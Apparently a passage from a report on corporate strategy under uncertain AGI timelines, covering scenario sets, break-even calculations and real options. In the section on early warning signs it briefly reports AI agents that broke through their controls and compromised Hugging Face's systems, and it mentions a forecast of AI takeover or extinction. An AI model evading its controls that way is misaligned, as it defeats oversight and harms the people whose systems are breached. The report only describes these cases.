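The two entries under "True AGI arrives" are the same, so only the other column can affect the choice. If p is the chance of AGI and G is what the company gains by preparing for jagged AI in a world where AI stays jagged, the expected gain from preparing is

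(1 − p) × G + p × 0

This is positive whenever p is below 1 and G is positive. A chief executive who thinks AGI is 90% likely should therefore still prepare for jagged AI, and does not need to follow the debate about dates. The reasoning is valid if nothing a company does beforehand matters once AGI arrives.

*VI. Thriving Through Transition* uses Pascal's wager to reach the opposite conclusion. It argues that preparing for an intelligence explosion that never comes would be a relatively small loss, while failing to prepare for a real one could end civilisation. This is closer to the best-known form of Pascal's argument, in which an infinite reward outweighs any finite loss. The two wagers differ over whether preparation works. BCG multiplies the chance of AGI by a benefit of zero, while *VI. Thriving Through Transition* multiplies it by the enormous loss that preparation would avert. The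 second method is seriously flawed as a guide to budgets, because a large enough imagined loss would justify spending any sum on any remote danger.

### What a company could still do before AGI

BCG's zero depends on AGI arriving complete. *Preparing despite uncertainty* argues that even if AGI takes 30 years, narrower systems will transform the economy in stages before then. For example, AI might do nine-tenths of an audit, leaving a partner to judge the rest and sign the accounts. BCG would class this as jagged AI, but its advice to find the best ways for AI to assist staff would not settle how many trainees the audit firm should hire, or what it should charge once clients know that most of the work costs almost nothing. Even complete AGI would need time to build factories and obtain permits, and companies would still be making decisions in the meantime.

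The table also leaves out the owners, who can take money out of a company before AGI arrives. Suppose a consultancy can either pay its shareholders $20 million now or spend it on a new office and training centre that will bring in $4 million at the end of each year for ten years. Suppose also that this income would stop as soon as AGI arrived.

| Yearly chance of AGI | Expected income from the project |
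|---|---|
| 0% | $40 million |
| 5% | $30 million |
| 10% | $23 million |
| 20% | $14 million |

Whether shareholders should take the dividend or fund the project depends on the probability of AGI, which cancelled out of BCG's wager. If that probability is 20% a year, they should take the dividend. If it is 10%, the project barely covers its cost, before allowing for interest.

Paying off debt could help a company survive a sudden fall in income that would otherwise let its lenders seize its remaining assets. But a shareholder who expects AGI soon might prefer that the company borrow more and pay the cash out to shareholders, because limited liability means that lenders bear part of the loss if the company fails. Lenders who also expected AGI soon would charge more interest or refuse to lend.

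A company could also sell assets whose value depends on office work. This helps only if it sells before buyers share its view and the money keeps its value afterwards. Nobody knows what a dollar would buy after AGI, but shareholders could put the proceeds into land or a wide range of companies.

Firms with scarce physical assets have the strongest reason to reject BCG's premise. Even if intelligence became cheap, using it would still require electricity, minerals and land, and the owners of these could charge more for them. A power station with a grid connection might be worth more after AGI than before. BCG's warning about lost customers applies better to a shopping centre, whose location is just as hard to copy but whose tenants depend on local wages. However, a government could tax or ration scarce assets during an emergency, which would limit the owners' gain.

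BCG's claim therefore holds for a company's methods and software, which AGI could copy or replace, but fails for its finances and physical property.

### Mollick's case for several plans

In 2024 Mollick argued in his newsletter, One Useful Thing, that organisations were neglecting the futures between no change and superintelligence. Many planned a decade or more ahead and allowed for recessions, elections and natural disasters, but very few allowed for AI that kept improving. He put part of the blame on talk of superintelligence, saying that both believers and sceptics encouraged leaders not to plan. Nobody can plan for a "machine god", he argued, so leaders who think that is the only AI future to plan for will not plan at all.

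Mollick described four futures, in which AI abilities level off, grow steadily, grow exponentially or reach AGI. He wanted organisations to plan for all four, using scenario exercises to test their strategies in each. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Co-Intelligence*, he considered steady and exponential growth the most likely. BCG's table covers both under "AI stays jagged", although a company might need very different staff and prices in each.

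Mollick's argument holds even if AGI is unlikely, as long as there is enough uncertainty to make a single official forecast reckless. Events since 2024 have made the first future look much less likely. In a 2026 interview, Mollick pointed out that the length of computing task AI could handle had grown from about half an hour to between four and six hours in a year (Sana Labs' *Ethan Mollick*). The approach's weakness is that a list of futures doesn't show how to divide a budget between them.

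In a December 2024 post reproduced by the software developer and blogger Willison, Mollick proposed judging how seriously a firm takes AI by whether assigned staff immediately try each new model on the firm's own tasks, and whether the firm changes any plans as a result. This costs little and doesn't require a forecast of when AGI will arrive. A firm that does it gets warning of AI advances that affect its own work, which makes it safer to wait on everything else.

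### What preparation costs

Many people argue that a company should prepare because being unprepared would do far more harm than preparing too early. Sarma and colleagues examine this "asymmetry of costs" for governments. The case for it is that failing to prepare for transformative AI in the early 2030s could have severe consequences, and everyone would see who was to blame. If transformative AI came in 2050 instead, the early spending would have bought skilled staff and ways of testing AI, which are useful anyway.

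The first objection is opportunity cost, since money and attention devoted to speculative scenarios are not available for present problems. Badly designed rules can also favour large firms over start-ups and discourage research, and nobody can count the inventions never pursued. Because these losses are scattered and slow to appear, decision-makers tend to give them too little weight. Sarma and colleagues add that the asymmetry argument, if pushed far enough, can justify almost any level of spending.

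They recommend actions that are useful in many futures. This works well for cheap, general measures, but a company's largest projects are seldom useful in every future. For those it needs at least a rough sum. The most that acting now is worth is

chance that AGI affects the company in the period × loss × extra share of the loss averted by starting now

The last term is a difference because the company could also act later, after a warning. Suppose AGI would cost a company $200 million. Starting a measure now would avert 15% of that loss, and starting it after a warning would avert 5%, so starting now saves an extra $20 million if AGI comes. With a 10% annual hazard and a two-year delay before the effects arrive, the company has a 19% chance of being affected by the end of 2030, and starting now is worth $3.8 million. On the expert panel's figures, the chance is about 3%, and starting now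 is worth about $600,000.

A $500,000 training programme with this effect would justify its cost in both cases, but a $3 million research group would do so only in the first. A $50 million rebuild wouldn't in either. Even if the rebuild averted the entire $200 million loss, and starting later would avert none of it, it would be worth only $38 million at a 19% chance. To break even, it would need a chance of at least 25%, or benefits that don't depend on AGI. This calculation leaves out losses after 2030, so it undervalues measures that keep working after that.

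Companies already spend large sums on AI. BCG's *As AI Investments Surge, CEOs Take the Lead* (2026) found that companies planned to raise AI spending from about 0.8% of revenue in 2025 to 1.7% in 2026. For a company with $1 billion in revenue, that is an increase from about $8 million to $17 million a year. BCG's *The Widening AI Value Gap* (2025) found that 60% of companies had gained little or no value from their AI investment. Yet Constellation Research reports that 94% of chief executives in the 2026 survey would keep investing even without returns.

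Boards may be adding to the pressure. BCG's *Sixty-One Percent of CEOs Say Their Boards Are Rushing AI Transformation* (2026), a survey of 351 chief executives and 274 board members, found that directors who were less confident in their knowledge of AI were more likely to think their company was moving too slowly. That could be because knowing less about AI makes directors more anxious, or because directors at companies that really are behind have had less chance to learn about it. In either case, a board's sense of urgency is poor evidence that an early start is worth the money.

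### Advice from people who sell AI services

When Tripathi urged other companies to rebuild their systems, he worked for one that sold AI engineering. Other advisers also have a commercial interest in AI. Glen Maguire, whose *AGI is coming. The future of work isn't ready* (2026) warns that companies are not ready for AGI, founded an AI consultancy. Roetzer's institute sells AI education. Board Agenda, which published Tripathi's article, has also published a warning to boards about a "gold rush" of AI consultancy work.

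Such advisers have no need to exaggerate how soon AGI will come. Maguire says the real risk is whether organisations can redesign work and develop their people, rather than whether AGI arrives next year. A consultancy can help with both tasks whenever AGI arrives. BCG argues against planning for AGI, but it also recommends work that it does itself. It wants clients to pursue "token-based competition", named after the units of text that AI models process. In *The Era of Token-Based Competition Is Here*, Kropp, Bedard and colleagues (2026) argue that once everyone can buy the same intelligence, the advantage goes to whoever applies it most productively. These advisers may be biased towards telling clients to do more, whatever the forecast.

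People without AI services to sell have given similar forecasts, so the conflict of interest cannot explain all the forecasts. Schulman, whose company mainly sells phone and internet connections, gave an earlier forecast than most. The conflict is a better reason to doubt the recommended purchases than the recommended date.

It also makes advice to cut spending more credible. Christoph Schweizer, BCG's chief executive, tells clients to cut AI spending where it only adds cost (Schweizer, in *The AI Bill Lands on the CEO’s Desk*). Associations Now's *A Path for CEOs on AI* (2026) suggests that many organisations may move more slowly and spend less than the hype implies. It compares a director who wants to "do something with AI" in 2026 with one who wanted to do something with the internet in 1998, in that the impulse is probably right but doesn't help in deciding what to do.

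### What today's tools already justify

Roetzer argues that a later date for AGI changes little for business leaders. Even if every AI laboratory shut down today, he says, "everything changes anyway" (Marketing AI Institute). Observer estimates that the effects of AI already in use would take more than a decade to spread through companies and labour markets. Mollick uses the term "capability overhang" for the abilities that people have yet to discover in existing models (quoted in Mimsical's *AI Is an Assistant, Not a Replacement*).

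Some evidence suggests that companies benefit more from present AI when they reorganise around it. In BCG's *Nearly Nine in Ten CEOs See Some Cost or Revenue Benefits* (2026), high performers were about seven times more likely than others to redesign their workflows and reshape the business from end to end with AI. But successful companies have more money to reorganise, so the survey can't show how much of their success came from reorganising.

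If today's tools justify a change, the company should make it without waiting to settle when AGI will arrive. This reasoning supports much of what advocates of AGI strategies recommend, but it makes their appeal to AGI unnecessary. Brunswick Review's *Coming Soon*, for example, recommends AI training and recruitment regardless of how a company defines AGI or when it arrives.

But today's tools are a poor guide to designing a system that must last until 2035. A company that reorganises around current AI will put people where the models fail, to check results and handle exceptions. Better models would make some of those jobs unnecessary and might need checking in other places. Mollick now describes working with AI as a relationship that people have to renegotiate as models improve (One Useful Thing's *Co-Existence and the End of Co-Intelligence*). This is a reason to prefer workflows the company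 can change cheaply to a single large redesign, even if AGI is decades away.

### Tripathi's list

The table applies the argument to Tripathi's main recommendations in Board Agenda.

| Recommendation | Worth doing without AGI? | What an early AGI date changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuild every system from the ground up | Only where today's AI would repay the cost | Raises the stakes, but could make the new system obsolete before it is finished |
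| Make research and development a central concern | Depends on the business | Leaves less time for research to pay off |
| Open an "AI studio" | Yes, if it tries new models on the company's own tasks | Makes frequent tests more valuable |
| Build ties with universities for recruits | Yes, as ordinary recruitment | Makes a slow supply of graduates less valuable |
| Set up ethics and safety committees | Yes, since staff already use AI | Little |
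| Hire neuroscientists, ethicists and other specialists | Only if there is work for them now | Little |

Only the complete rebuild clearly depends on a date around 2030, and it is also the hardest to defend, because it costs the most and nobody can yet specify a system fit for AGI. A company could still replace one old system at a time, starting where present AI would save the most, and choose contracts that let it switch models.

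The committee and the studio would make sense even if Tripathi had never mentioned 2030. But his plan for the studio needs updating, because AI developers have since combined the techniques he wanted companies to simulate. A company would now learn more by testing finished models on its own invoices or contracts.

Tripathi's list omits the decisions that depend most on when AGI arrives. A consultancy that signs a fifteen-year lease, borrows against future fees or promises new pensions is betting that people will still pay for its work in the 2030s, whether or not it has an AGI strategy. Finance directors usually make those decisions, but Tripathi addressed his advice to chief information officers.

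## Scenarios of 2030 offered to companies

A scenario is a consistent description of one possible future, which a company uses to test its plans rather than as a prediction. For example, a consultancy deciding on a fifteen-year lease cannot wait for forecasters to agree about AGI, but it can consider several scenarios for 2030 and see in which of them it would regret signing.

### How scenario planning works

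The oil company Shell made scenarios a well-known business tool in the early 1970s. Its planners, led by Pierre Wack, saw that the industry took cheap and growing oil supplies for granted, although the main exporting countries had good reasons to hold back production. They described a future in which those countries did so and the price jumped. In October 1973 Arab producers cut supplies, and within months the price had roughly quadrupled. Shell's managers had at least considered how they would respond. Wack later thought the team's first scenarios had achieved little because they only set out uncertainties managers already knew about, while the later ones challenged managers' assumptions. Shell's success is weak evidence for the method, though, because people tend to forget the cases where companies prepared for oil shocks that never came.

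In the simplest version of scenario planning, described in O'Reilly's *Scenario Planning for AI and the Jobless Future*, planners choose the two most important uncertainties and draw them as crossing lines, making four quadrants that each represent a different future. They then look for actions that make sense in all four. An action is called a robust choice if it does acceptably well across many futures, even if it isn't the best in any of them.

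Planners also list early signs of each future, which O'Reilly's *What If AI in 2026 and Beyond* calls "news from the future". Snyder begins the Wharton scenarios with such signs from the previous six months, including AI agents that broke through their controls and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Snyder warns that these signs often point in very different directions.

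Two uncertainties may be too few for AI. In *Advanced AI*, Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) started with 25 uncertainties and kept the nine that seemed most independent, such as whether AI can speed up AI research at least threefold. If each has two possible outcomes, there are 512 possible futures. The team discarded those it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, grouped the rest, and arrived at five scenarios, each with two endings.

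Some of the discarded futures were quite likely. The team, which works at the think tank Centre for Future Generations, left out a world in which anyone can download powerful models and nobody misuses them on a large scale. In its account of the method, the centre says the team omitted this world because misuse matters more to policymakers, "not because it is unlikely". A company therefore can't conclude that a future won't happen just because a published set of scenarios leaves it out.

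### What the published futures contain

The consultancy EY wrote its set for companies. EY's *Unlocking Possibilities* describes four versions of 2030:

- In "Growth", AI improves steadily. Specialised agents become very good at finance, legal and personnel work, so back offices need few people.
- In "Transform", AGI arrives, and trustworthy, widely available systems automate complex work.
- In "Constraint", AI causes trading malfunctions, errors in financial reports and wrong diagnoses. Companies face new liabilities and slow down.
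- In "Collapse", one organisation gets so far ahead in AI that it reshapes every knowledge-based industry.

For each scenario, EY lists questions for executives and the traits of companies that succeed. In the Collapse scenario, for example, it asks what safeguards would reduce reliance on a single AI provider. EY gives no axes and no probabilities of its own.

The definitions of EY's scenarios are inconsistent. In Transform, AGI "massively" augments people according to EY's website, but reshapes companies "without humans" according to The Information's *Four AI futures for enterprise tech* (2025), an article based on EY's framework. The website's main description of Constraint attributes it to AI failures, while its summary attributes it to regulation. A company preparing for failures would keep staff who can take over from the AI, whereas one preparing for regulation might mainly need lawyers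 and good records. A board should decide which version it is using before testing anything.

Gartner's scenarios are beliefs about AGI, not descriptions of 2030, and several could be true at once. For example, AGI could be both unpredictable and irrelevant to a particular firm. Gartner tells companies that expect AGI to watch for progress that beats expectations, especially in systems that combine several AI techniques. It tells companies that think AGI is impossible to watch for fading hype and slowing advances, and to reconsider their view from time to time. Some of these signs are poor tests. If many companies mention AGI in their mission statements, Gartner would take that as evidence that it serves as a guiding vision, but a marketing department can add the term regardless of what the technology can do.

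The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, published scenarios that differ only in the pace of AI progress. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) scores AI from 1 to 5 on nine human abilities, with 5 roughly equal to a person. The best systems of late 2024 scored 2 or 3 on every ability. In the scenario where progress accelerates, AI reaches 5 by 2030 on everything except physical manipulation and robotics, where it reaches 4. The paper reserves the name AGI for a variant of this scenario in which those two also reach 5, but the main version would already count as AGI under a definition limited to cognitive work.

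| Set | What varies | Futures | Where AGI appears | Probabilities | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EY | No stated axes | Growth, Transform, Constraint, Collapse | Transform | None | Questions for executives and traits of successful firms |
| Gartner | Belief about AGI | Coming, impossible, unpredictable, irrelevant, a vision | Subject of all five | None | Signs for companies to watch |
| Hobbs and colleagues | Pace of AI progress | Stalls, slows, continues, accelerates | Variant of "accelerates" | Deliberately none | Governments should consider the full range |

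Other scenario sets add conditions that a company might overlook. The World Economic Forum's *Here are four ways AI and talent trends could reshape jobs by 2030* (2026) varies AI progress and workforce readiness separately, so fast AI can arrive in a country whether or not its workers are prepared for it. The Centre for Future Generations does the same with the speed of progress and how far a single developer dominates.

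### How quickly a set goes out of date

Hobbs and colleagues attach numbers to their scenarios, so the scenarios can be compared with what has happened since. They estimate the length of software tasks that AI would complete with 50% reliability in mid-2030, which METR calls the 50% time horizon.

| Future | Assumption | Task length in mid-2030 | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Plateau at twice the 2025 level | 4 hours | Speed of passenger aircraft since 1960 |
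| Progress slows | Each doubling takes 30% longer | 2 days | Antibiotic discovery after the 1960s |
| Progress continues | Doubling at the recent rate | 24 days | Moore's law for computer chips |
| Progress accelerates | Each doubling is 10% faster | More than a month | Cost of DNA sequencing |

The paper uses information up to October 2025, and AI has already overtaken the first row, the stalled future. Even the lowest estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, five hours, is above the limit that scenario sets for 2030. The scenario also has AI managing some university-level mathematics, but AI has since solved a Millennium Prize problem.

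A company can drop this version of the stalled future but should still consider a plateau. Hobbs and colleagues point out that AI could advance rapidly until 2027 and then stop. Companies would then have far more capable AI than in the stalled future, and years to adapt to it.

The task lengths in the other three rows are at or beyond the point where METR considers its measurements unreliable, so a company can no longer use task length, the most obvious early sign, to tell which of these futures it is in. It would do better to watch for the particular weaknesses that define the paper's variants. In "Forgetful AI", systems do long tasks but cannot durably learn anything new, so a firm would still need experienced employees. In "Digital-Only AI", an accountancy firm would face great change, while a plumber would face very little.

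The accelerating future is also more extreme than its assumption sounds. Suppose the next doubling takes seven months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The time needed for all future doublings is then

7 + 6.3 + 5.67 + … = 7 / (1 − 0.9) = 70 months

On this assumption, in less than six years AI could complete software tasks of any length. Something would presumably interrupt the trend first, but a director who considers "10% faster" a cautious adjustment may not realize how dramatic a change it implies.

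### An insurer in EY's four futures

A hypothetical insurer with 1,000 staff covers homes and cars, and insures accountants and doctors against claims for professional mistakes. The table shows how the five main parts of its plan to 2030 would fare in EY's futures.

| Part of the plan | Growth | Transform | Constraint | Collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move customer records off a 30-year-old system | Useful | Useful | Useful | Useful |
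| Let AI settle small claims alone | Saves money | Saves money, but rivals do the same | May have to stop | Depends on one supplier |
| Lease an office for 400 claims staff for 15 years | Partly empty | Almost empty | Full | Partly empty |
| Sign an exclusive five-year AI contract | Acceptable | Probably outdated | Pays for AI it can't use | Hard to escape |
| Sell more cover for professional mistakes | Steady income | Fewer professionals to insure | Claims rise | Fewer independent firms to insure |

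Only the records project remains unchanged. People and AI both need accurate records, whoever supplies the AI, but the insurer must be able to move its data to another system later. The project must also pay for itself with present technology, because the table shows only that it is useful, not that it is worth the cost.

The insurer can keep two other parts of its plan if it changes them. It can let AI settle small claims if it retains enough trained people to take over. It can also replace the exclusive contract with one that lets it switch suppliers. That would have helped in June 2026, when Anthropic abruptly disabled two models.

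The lease needs a larger change. Suppose the fifteen-year lease costs $4 million a year and a five-year lease on the same office costs $4.8 million. The shorter lease costs an extra $4 million over five years, but it frees the insurer from $40 million of rent over the following ten. In Constraint, where the office stays full, the insurer would have been better off with the long lease. The shorter lease is still the robust choice, because the insurer can lose at most $4 million in the first five years, plus any rise in rent afterwards.

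The fifth part of the plan concerns a risk that the board might not have connected with AI. In EY's Constraint future, AI makes mistakes in financial reports and diagnoses. This insurer insures accountants and doctors against such mistakes, so its greatest exposure to AI may be in policies it has already sold rather than in its own software. It can ask clients how they use AI, then change its prices and wording when the policies come up for renewal. This makes sense in every future, since many doctors already use AI.

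EY's futures differ in what AI can do, how far people trust it and who controls it, but not in whether customers have wages, which an insurer also depends on. *AI will Transform the Future* (Ingram, 2026) offers risk managers four futures built around employment. In one of them, published by the Society of Actuaries (2026), companies lay off so many people that demand falls, which leads to more layoffs and a long slump. Households might then cancel insurance just as the insurer's investments lost value. Short leases and good records would help only a little. The insurer would also need enough spare capital to survive a recession, a need that the test against EY's futures would not have revealed.

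### RAND's games

RAND uses tabletop games to try to find out how people would respond to a crisis, which the reader of a written scenario has to guess. *Infinite Potential* reports on 26 games held between April 2025 and May 2026, using two scenarios, "Economic Crisis" and "Business and Civil Society". A typical game had 10 to 16 players and lasted two hours. The players included former government officials, leaders from business and civil society, AI policy experts and think tank researchers from the United States, Europe and Asia.

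In nearly every game, players warned that AGI could displace whole categories of workers much faster than retraining or unemployment programmes could respond. They also worried that if output grew while employment fell, the government would collect less income tax just as more people needed its help. Players repeatedly warned that a few AI companies could become powerful enough to resist oversight. They found no good answer to competition with China, because adopting AI faster could worsen instability at home, while slowing down could weaken the country's position abroad.

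RAND addresses its recommendations to governments, but a company can use them as a list of measures it might face. They include emergency spending powers triggered when job losses pass a threshold, international agreements on taxing AI, and trials of shorter working weeks and universal basic income. The insurer could ask, for instance, how a tax on AI would affect the savings it expects from automating claims.

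The games are weak evidence of what would really happen. According to a companion report from RAND, every game presents a future in which AGI advances faster than governments can manage it. When players conclude that governments would be overwhelmed, they are partly repeating the premise. They also had only two hours and none of their own money or jobs at risk. A real chief executive facing the same crisis would receive months of conflicting information and answer to lenders and shareholders.

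Agreement across the 26 games is also limited evidence, because every group started from one of two crises, and people who accept an invitation to discuss AGI may already share many opinions. RAND combined the notes with an internal AI tool and reviewed the results, but the summary could still have left out a minority view. The companion report also covers 26 games, including some that used the Business and Civil Society scenario. The two sets may overlap, so the total may be fewer than 52. The games are much more useful for finding problems a company has overlooked than for estimating how likely those problems are.

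### Missing extremes and the comfortable middle

The insurer's lease rested on an unwritten assumption that 400 people would still be handling claims in 2041. Scenarios are good at exposing such assumptions. BCG advises leaders to plan for one kind of AI, but even its own think tank published four futures for 2050. Euro.cz's *Co čeká svět v roce 2050* reports that the think tank chose them as credible worlds beyond ordinary thinking, not as the most likely ones.

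Scenario sets written for companies often omit the worst cases. In EY's only scenario with AGI, the systems are trustworthy and widely available. By contrast, in *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) offered their best guess at how superhuman AI would arrive. The later *AI 2040* summarizes the outcome they predicted as human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power.

Leaving extinction out of a corporate plan is defensible, since an insurer can't do anything about it. Omitting less extreme cases is harder to excuse, because a government ban on new models, a two-year pause or mass unemployment could each ruin a company that would have had time to prepare. Axios includes a political shutdown of AI among its four outcomes, and a company using EY's set could add one itself.

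Readers also tend to prepare for the mildest future. In March and April 2025, The Information surveyed 261 of its readers about EY's four futures. The table shows the share who thought each future likely within 12 months and the share who felt prepared for it. Respondents could call more than one future likely.

| Future | Likely within 12 months | Prepared |
|---|---|---|
| Growth | 72% | 63% |
| Transform | 40% | 38% |
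| Constraint | 15% | 28% |
| Collapse | 22% | 26% |

The one-year figures are not worrying in themselves, because it is sensible to prepare most for what seems most likely. But 55% of respondents thought that Transform would happen within three years, and only 38% felt ready for it. The survey is a rough guide at best, because it ran as "Partner Content", more than a third of respondents worked in technology, media or telecommunications, and nearly half were at companies with revenue below $10 million. The nine experts whom Hobbs and colleagues interviewed also expected one of the two middle futures, though all considered a much wider range plausible.

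Real events can combine scenarios that a set presents separately. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* states that the real future will contain elements of all five of its scenarios. The insurer might face Growth until 2028, then Constraint after a serious accident, and Transform in 2031. A plan that works in each scenario separately could still fail if the insurer dismissed its claims staff during Growth and needed them back during Constraint.

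Adding detail to a scenario makes it more persuasive but less likely. If a scenario depends on six independent developments, each with a 70% chance of happening, the chance that all six happen is about 12%. A company should therefore test its plans against a scenario's main features and ignore most of the detail.

The most serious weakness of a set of scenarios is that it doesn't show how much to spend on preparing for each one. Given four scenarios without probabilities, a board may weight them equally, which puts the chance of AGI by 2030 at 25% if one of them includes AGI. Splitting EY's Transform scenario into a good and a bad version would raise that to 40%, with no new evidence about AI. Published forecasts range from about 7% to more than half.

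Choosing only what works in every future avoids the question but rules out any large bet. Suppose the insurer could spend $10 million on a small subsidiary run almost entirely by AI, which would be worth $60 million in Transform and nothing in the other three futures. This rule would exclude the subsidiary. But if Transform had a 25% chance, the subsidiary's expected value would be $15 million, making it a good investment. At 7%, the expected value would be about $4 million, making it a bad one.

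## How to decide when the date is unknown

The insurer's AI subsidiary would cost $10 million and be worth $60 million in EY's Transform future, so it is a good investment if that future has more than a one-in-six chance. A director who puts the chance at 25% and another who puts it at 60% can both vote for it without agreeing about AGI. In many decisions like this, the board has to judge whether a probability is above a threshold, which is usually easier than agreeing on a date.

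Hugh Courtney, a business professor and former McKinsey consultant, recommends this kind of backward reasoning when nobody can forecast the result of an investment. In McKinsey's *A fresh look at strategy under uncertainty* (2008), he describes a company considering whether to spend $10 million on a laboratory to develop an untried therapy. Its analysts can't predict the return, but they can work out what the company would have to believe for the laboratory to earn 15%, such as the chance of finding a treatment, the time to market and the price. They can then compare those conditions with the history of other drugs. If the laboratory would need the most successful launch ever, the company can reject the investment. There are no earlier AGI launches to compare with, so a company has to use published forecasts, which are a poorer guide.

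### The break-even risk for a long-lived asset

Suppose an asset costs 100 and earns 18 at the end of each year for ten years, and the company discounts future income at 8% a year. Suppose also that the income would stop for good once AGI arrived. If the annual hazard is h, the asset's net value is

−C + R × (q + q² + … + qⁿ), where q = (1 − h) / (1 + r)

Here C is the cost, R the yearly income, n the number of years and r the discount rate. With no risk of AGI, q is about 0.926 and the ten terms in brackets add up to 6.71, so the income is worth about 121 and the net value is about +21. At a hazard of 10% a year, q falls to 0.833 and the terms add up to 4.19, so the net value is about −25.

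The asset breaks even at an AGI hazard of about 3.9% a year, or roughly a one-in-three chance of AGI within the ten years. The board can therefore ask whether the chance over the asset's life is above or below one in three, without having to estimate when AGI will arrive.

The expert panel's forecast of about 1.6% a year until 2039 is well under the threshold and gives the asset a net value of about +12. Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo disagree sharply about the next two years, but both should turn the asset down. Erdil's answers imply a hazard of about 10% until the end of 2028 and 4% after that, which gives a net value of about −11. Kokotajlo's answers imply a larger loss. The AI Impacts survey's median of 2042 implies about 4.2% a year, which is too close to the threshold to support either choice.

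The threshold also depends on how soon the asset earns its income. An asset with the same cost and the same value in a world without AGI would break even at about 12% a year if it earned its income in two years. The assumption that income stops as soon as AGI arrives is also severe. If customers took two years to leave, the ten-year asset would break even at 6.6% instead of 3.9%.

Using the hazard for AGI as h can also make the risk look too small, because AI that falls well short of AGI could make a specialised asset obsolete. So h should be the chance that any AI does so in a given year. For a call centre, that could be far higher than any forecaster's hazard for AGI, though it might be lower for a warehouse.

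### Build, lease or wait

A company often has more than two choices. Suppose it can build a new service centre, rent one on a flexible lease, or wait and lose the opportunity. AI may disrupt the business early, before the centre has paid for itself, or late. The table shows the company's profit or loss in each case, along with the regret, which is how much less a choice earns than the best choice would have earned in the same future.

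| Choice | Profit if early | Profit if late | Regret if early | Regret if late | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build | −60 | +40 | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Flexible lease | −5 | +20 | 5 | 20 | 20 |
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 40 |

If p is the chance of early disruption, building has an expected value of 40 − 100p and leasing has an expected value of 20 − 25p. Building is best when p is below about 27%, leasing is best between that point and 80%, and waiting is best above 80%.

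| Chance of early disruption | Build | Lease | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 33 | 18.3 | 0 |
| 34% | 6 | 11.5 | 0 |
| 50% | −10 | 7.5 | 0 |
| 75% | −35 | 1.3 | 0 |
| 90% | −50 | −2.5 | 0 |

People who put the chance between 30% and 75% should choose the same lease. If "early" means by the end of 2030, and AGI would disrupt the business at once, that range includes the Metaculus forecast and the even odds that Demis Hassabis reportedly gives. The expert panel's 7% falls outside it, so a board that trusts the panel should build. Boards should focus their debate on whether the chance is above or below 27%, though a small error there costs little. At a true chance of 20%, a company that leased instead of building would give up an expected profit of 5.

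The delay between AGI and its effects matters more here than most arguments about timelines. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in any year, given that it hasn't arrived already, there is a 34% chance that it arrives by the end of 2030, which favours the lease. But if its effects take another two years, there is a 19% chance that they arrive by then, which favours building.

The lease also has the smallest maximum regret, so a board that refused to give any probability could choose it on that basis. But this rule doesn't account for how likely each future is. It would still favour the lease if early disruption had a 1% chance, when building would be worth nearly twice as much. The result also depends on which alternatives are on the list. If the list included a much larger centre that earns 90 if disruption is late and loses 100 if it is early, the largest regret would be 60 for building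 the original centre and 70 for the lease. The rule would then favour building, even though neither option has changed.

A board that looked only at the worst case would wait, because waiting can't lose money. Expected value, however, doesn't account for whether the company could survive a loss of 60. A company with reserves of 50 would go bankrupt, so it shouldn't build even at a 10% chance of early disruption unless someone else shares the loss.

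### The value of waiting to learn

In the table, a company that waits gets nothing because the opportunity disappears, but often it could build a year later, knowing more. Economists call this a real option, meaning the right but not the obligation to invest later. *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (1982), an early paper on the subject, showed that "invest if benefits exceed costs" is a bad rule for a project the company can't undo, because investing now gives up the chance to wait for better information. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's 1994 book *Investment under Uncertainty* made the idea a standard part of economics.

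Suppose early disruption has a 30% chance. Building now has an expected value of 10, and the lease has an expected value of 12.5. If the company could wait a year, learn for certain whether disruption would be early, and then build at an extra cost of 10, it would build only in the late case. Its expected profit would be 0.7 × 30 = 21, about twice the value of building today.

The result depends on how much the company learns. If the evidence after a year were right only 80% of the time, the expected profit from waiting would fall to about 13, barely better than the lease. At 70% it would be about 8, and the company should take the lease now. Forecasters with access to the same reports still disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive, so a board shouldn't assume that another year will resolve the question. It may learn more from watching its own customers.

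The more serious weakness is organisational. *What Is Not a Real Option* (Adner and Levinthal, 2004) argues that an option is valuable because the company can abandon it, and that splitting one large payment into several small ones achieves nothing if the company always makes the next payment. Unlike the holder of a financial option, a company running a project usually has no market price or expiry date to guide that decision. It can show that a project has succeeded, but it can never prove that an unsuccessful one would still have failed with more time, more money or a different market. The managers who run the project also have different incentives from the executives who decide whether to fund it.

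Companies running AI pilots are unusually prone to paying for "options" for years without exercising or ending one. If a trial of automated claims processing fails in March, its manager can say that a better model came out in April, and will often be right. Adner and Levinthal's remedy is to fix the scope, deadline and criteria for success before starting. However, a strict deadline may end a project that has failed at its original purpose but discovered another. That risk is probably worth taking for an insurer with twenty pilots, but it may not be for a research company whose discoveries are its product.

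Twenty years after that critique, Chintakananda, McIntyre and Tong (2024), in *Real Options*, still found unresolved questions about the strategic value of real options and when companies should use them. A company can apply the basic lesson without the advanced mathematics by pricing a reversible version of a commitment before making one it can't undo.

### Testing a choice against many futures

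Robust decision making goes further and does without a single best forecast. Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, says it aims to improve decisions rather than predictions. Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND developed the method for problems such as climate policy and water supply, where experts disagree about the odds and even about how the system works.

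Analysts start with a plan the organisation is considering and simulate how it performs in hundreds or thousands of futures. They look for the combinations of conditions in which it fails, change the plan to deal with those conditions, and test it again. The revised plan often includes signs to watch for and steps to take if they appear. Decision-makers can compare the trade-offs between plans and discuss how likely the dangerous conditions are without having to agree on the probability of everything else.

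A small version fits in a spreadsheet. The next table uses the same asset, which costs 100, and varies the annual hazard and the share of the asset's income that AGI would take away.

| Annual hazard | AGI takes a quarter of the income | AGI takes half | AGI takes all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | +18 | +15 | +10 |
| 5% | +14 | +8 | −5 |
| 10% | +9 | −2 | −25 |
| 20% | +3 | −15 | −51 |

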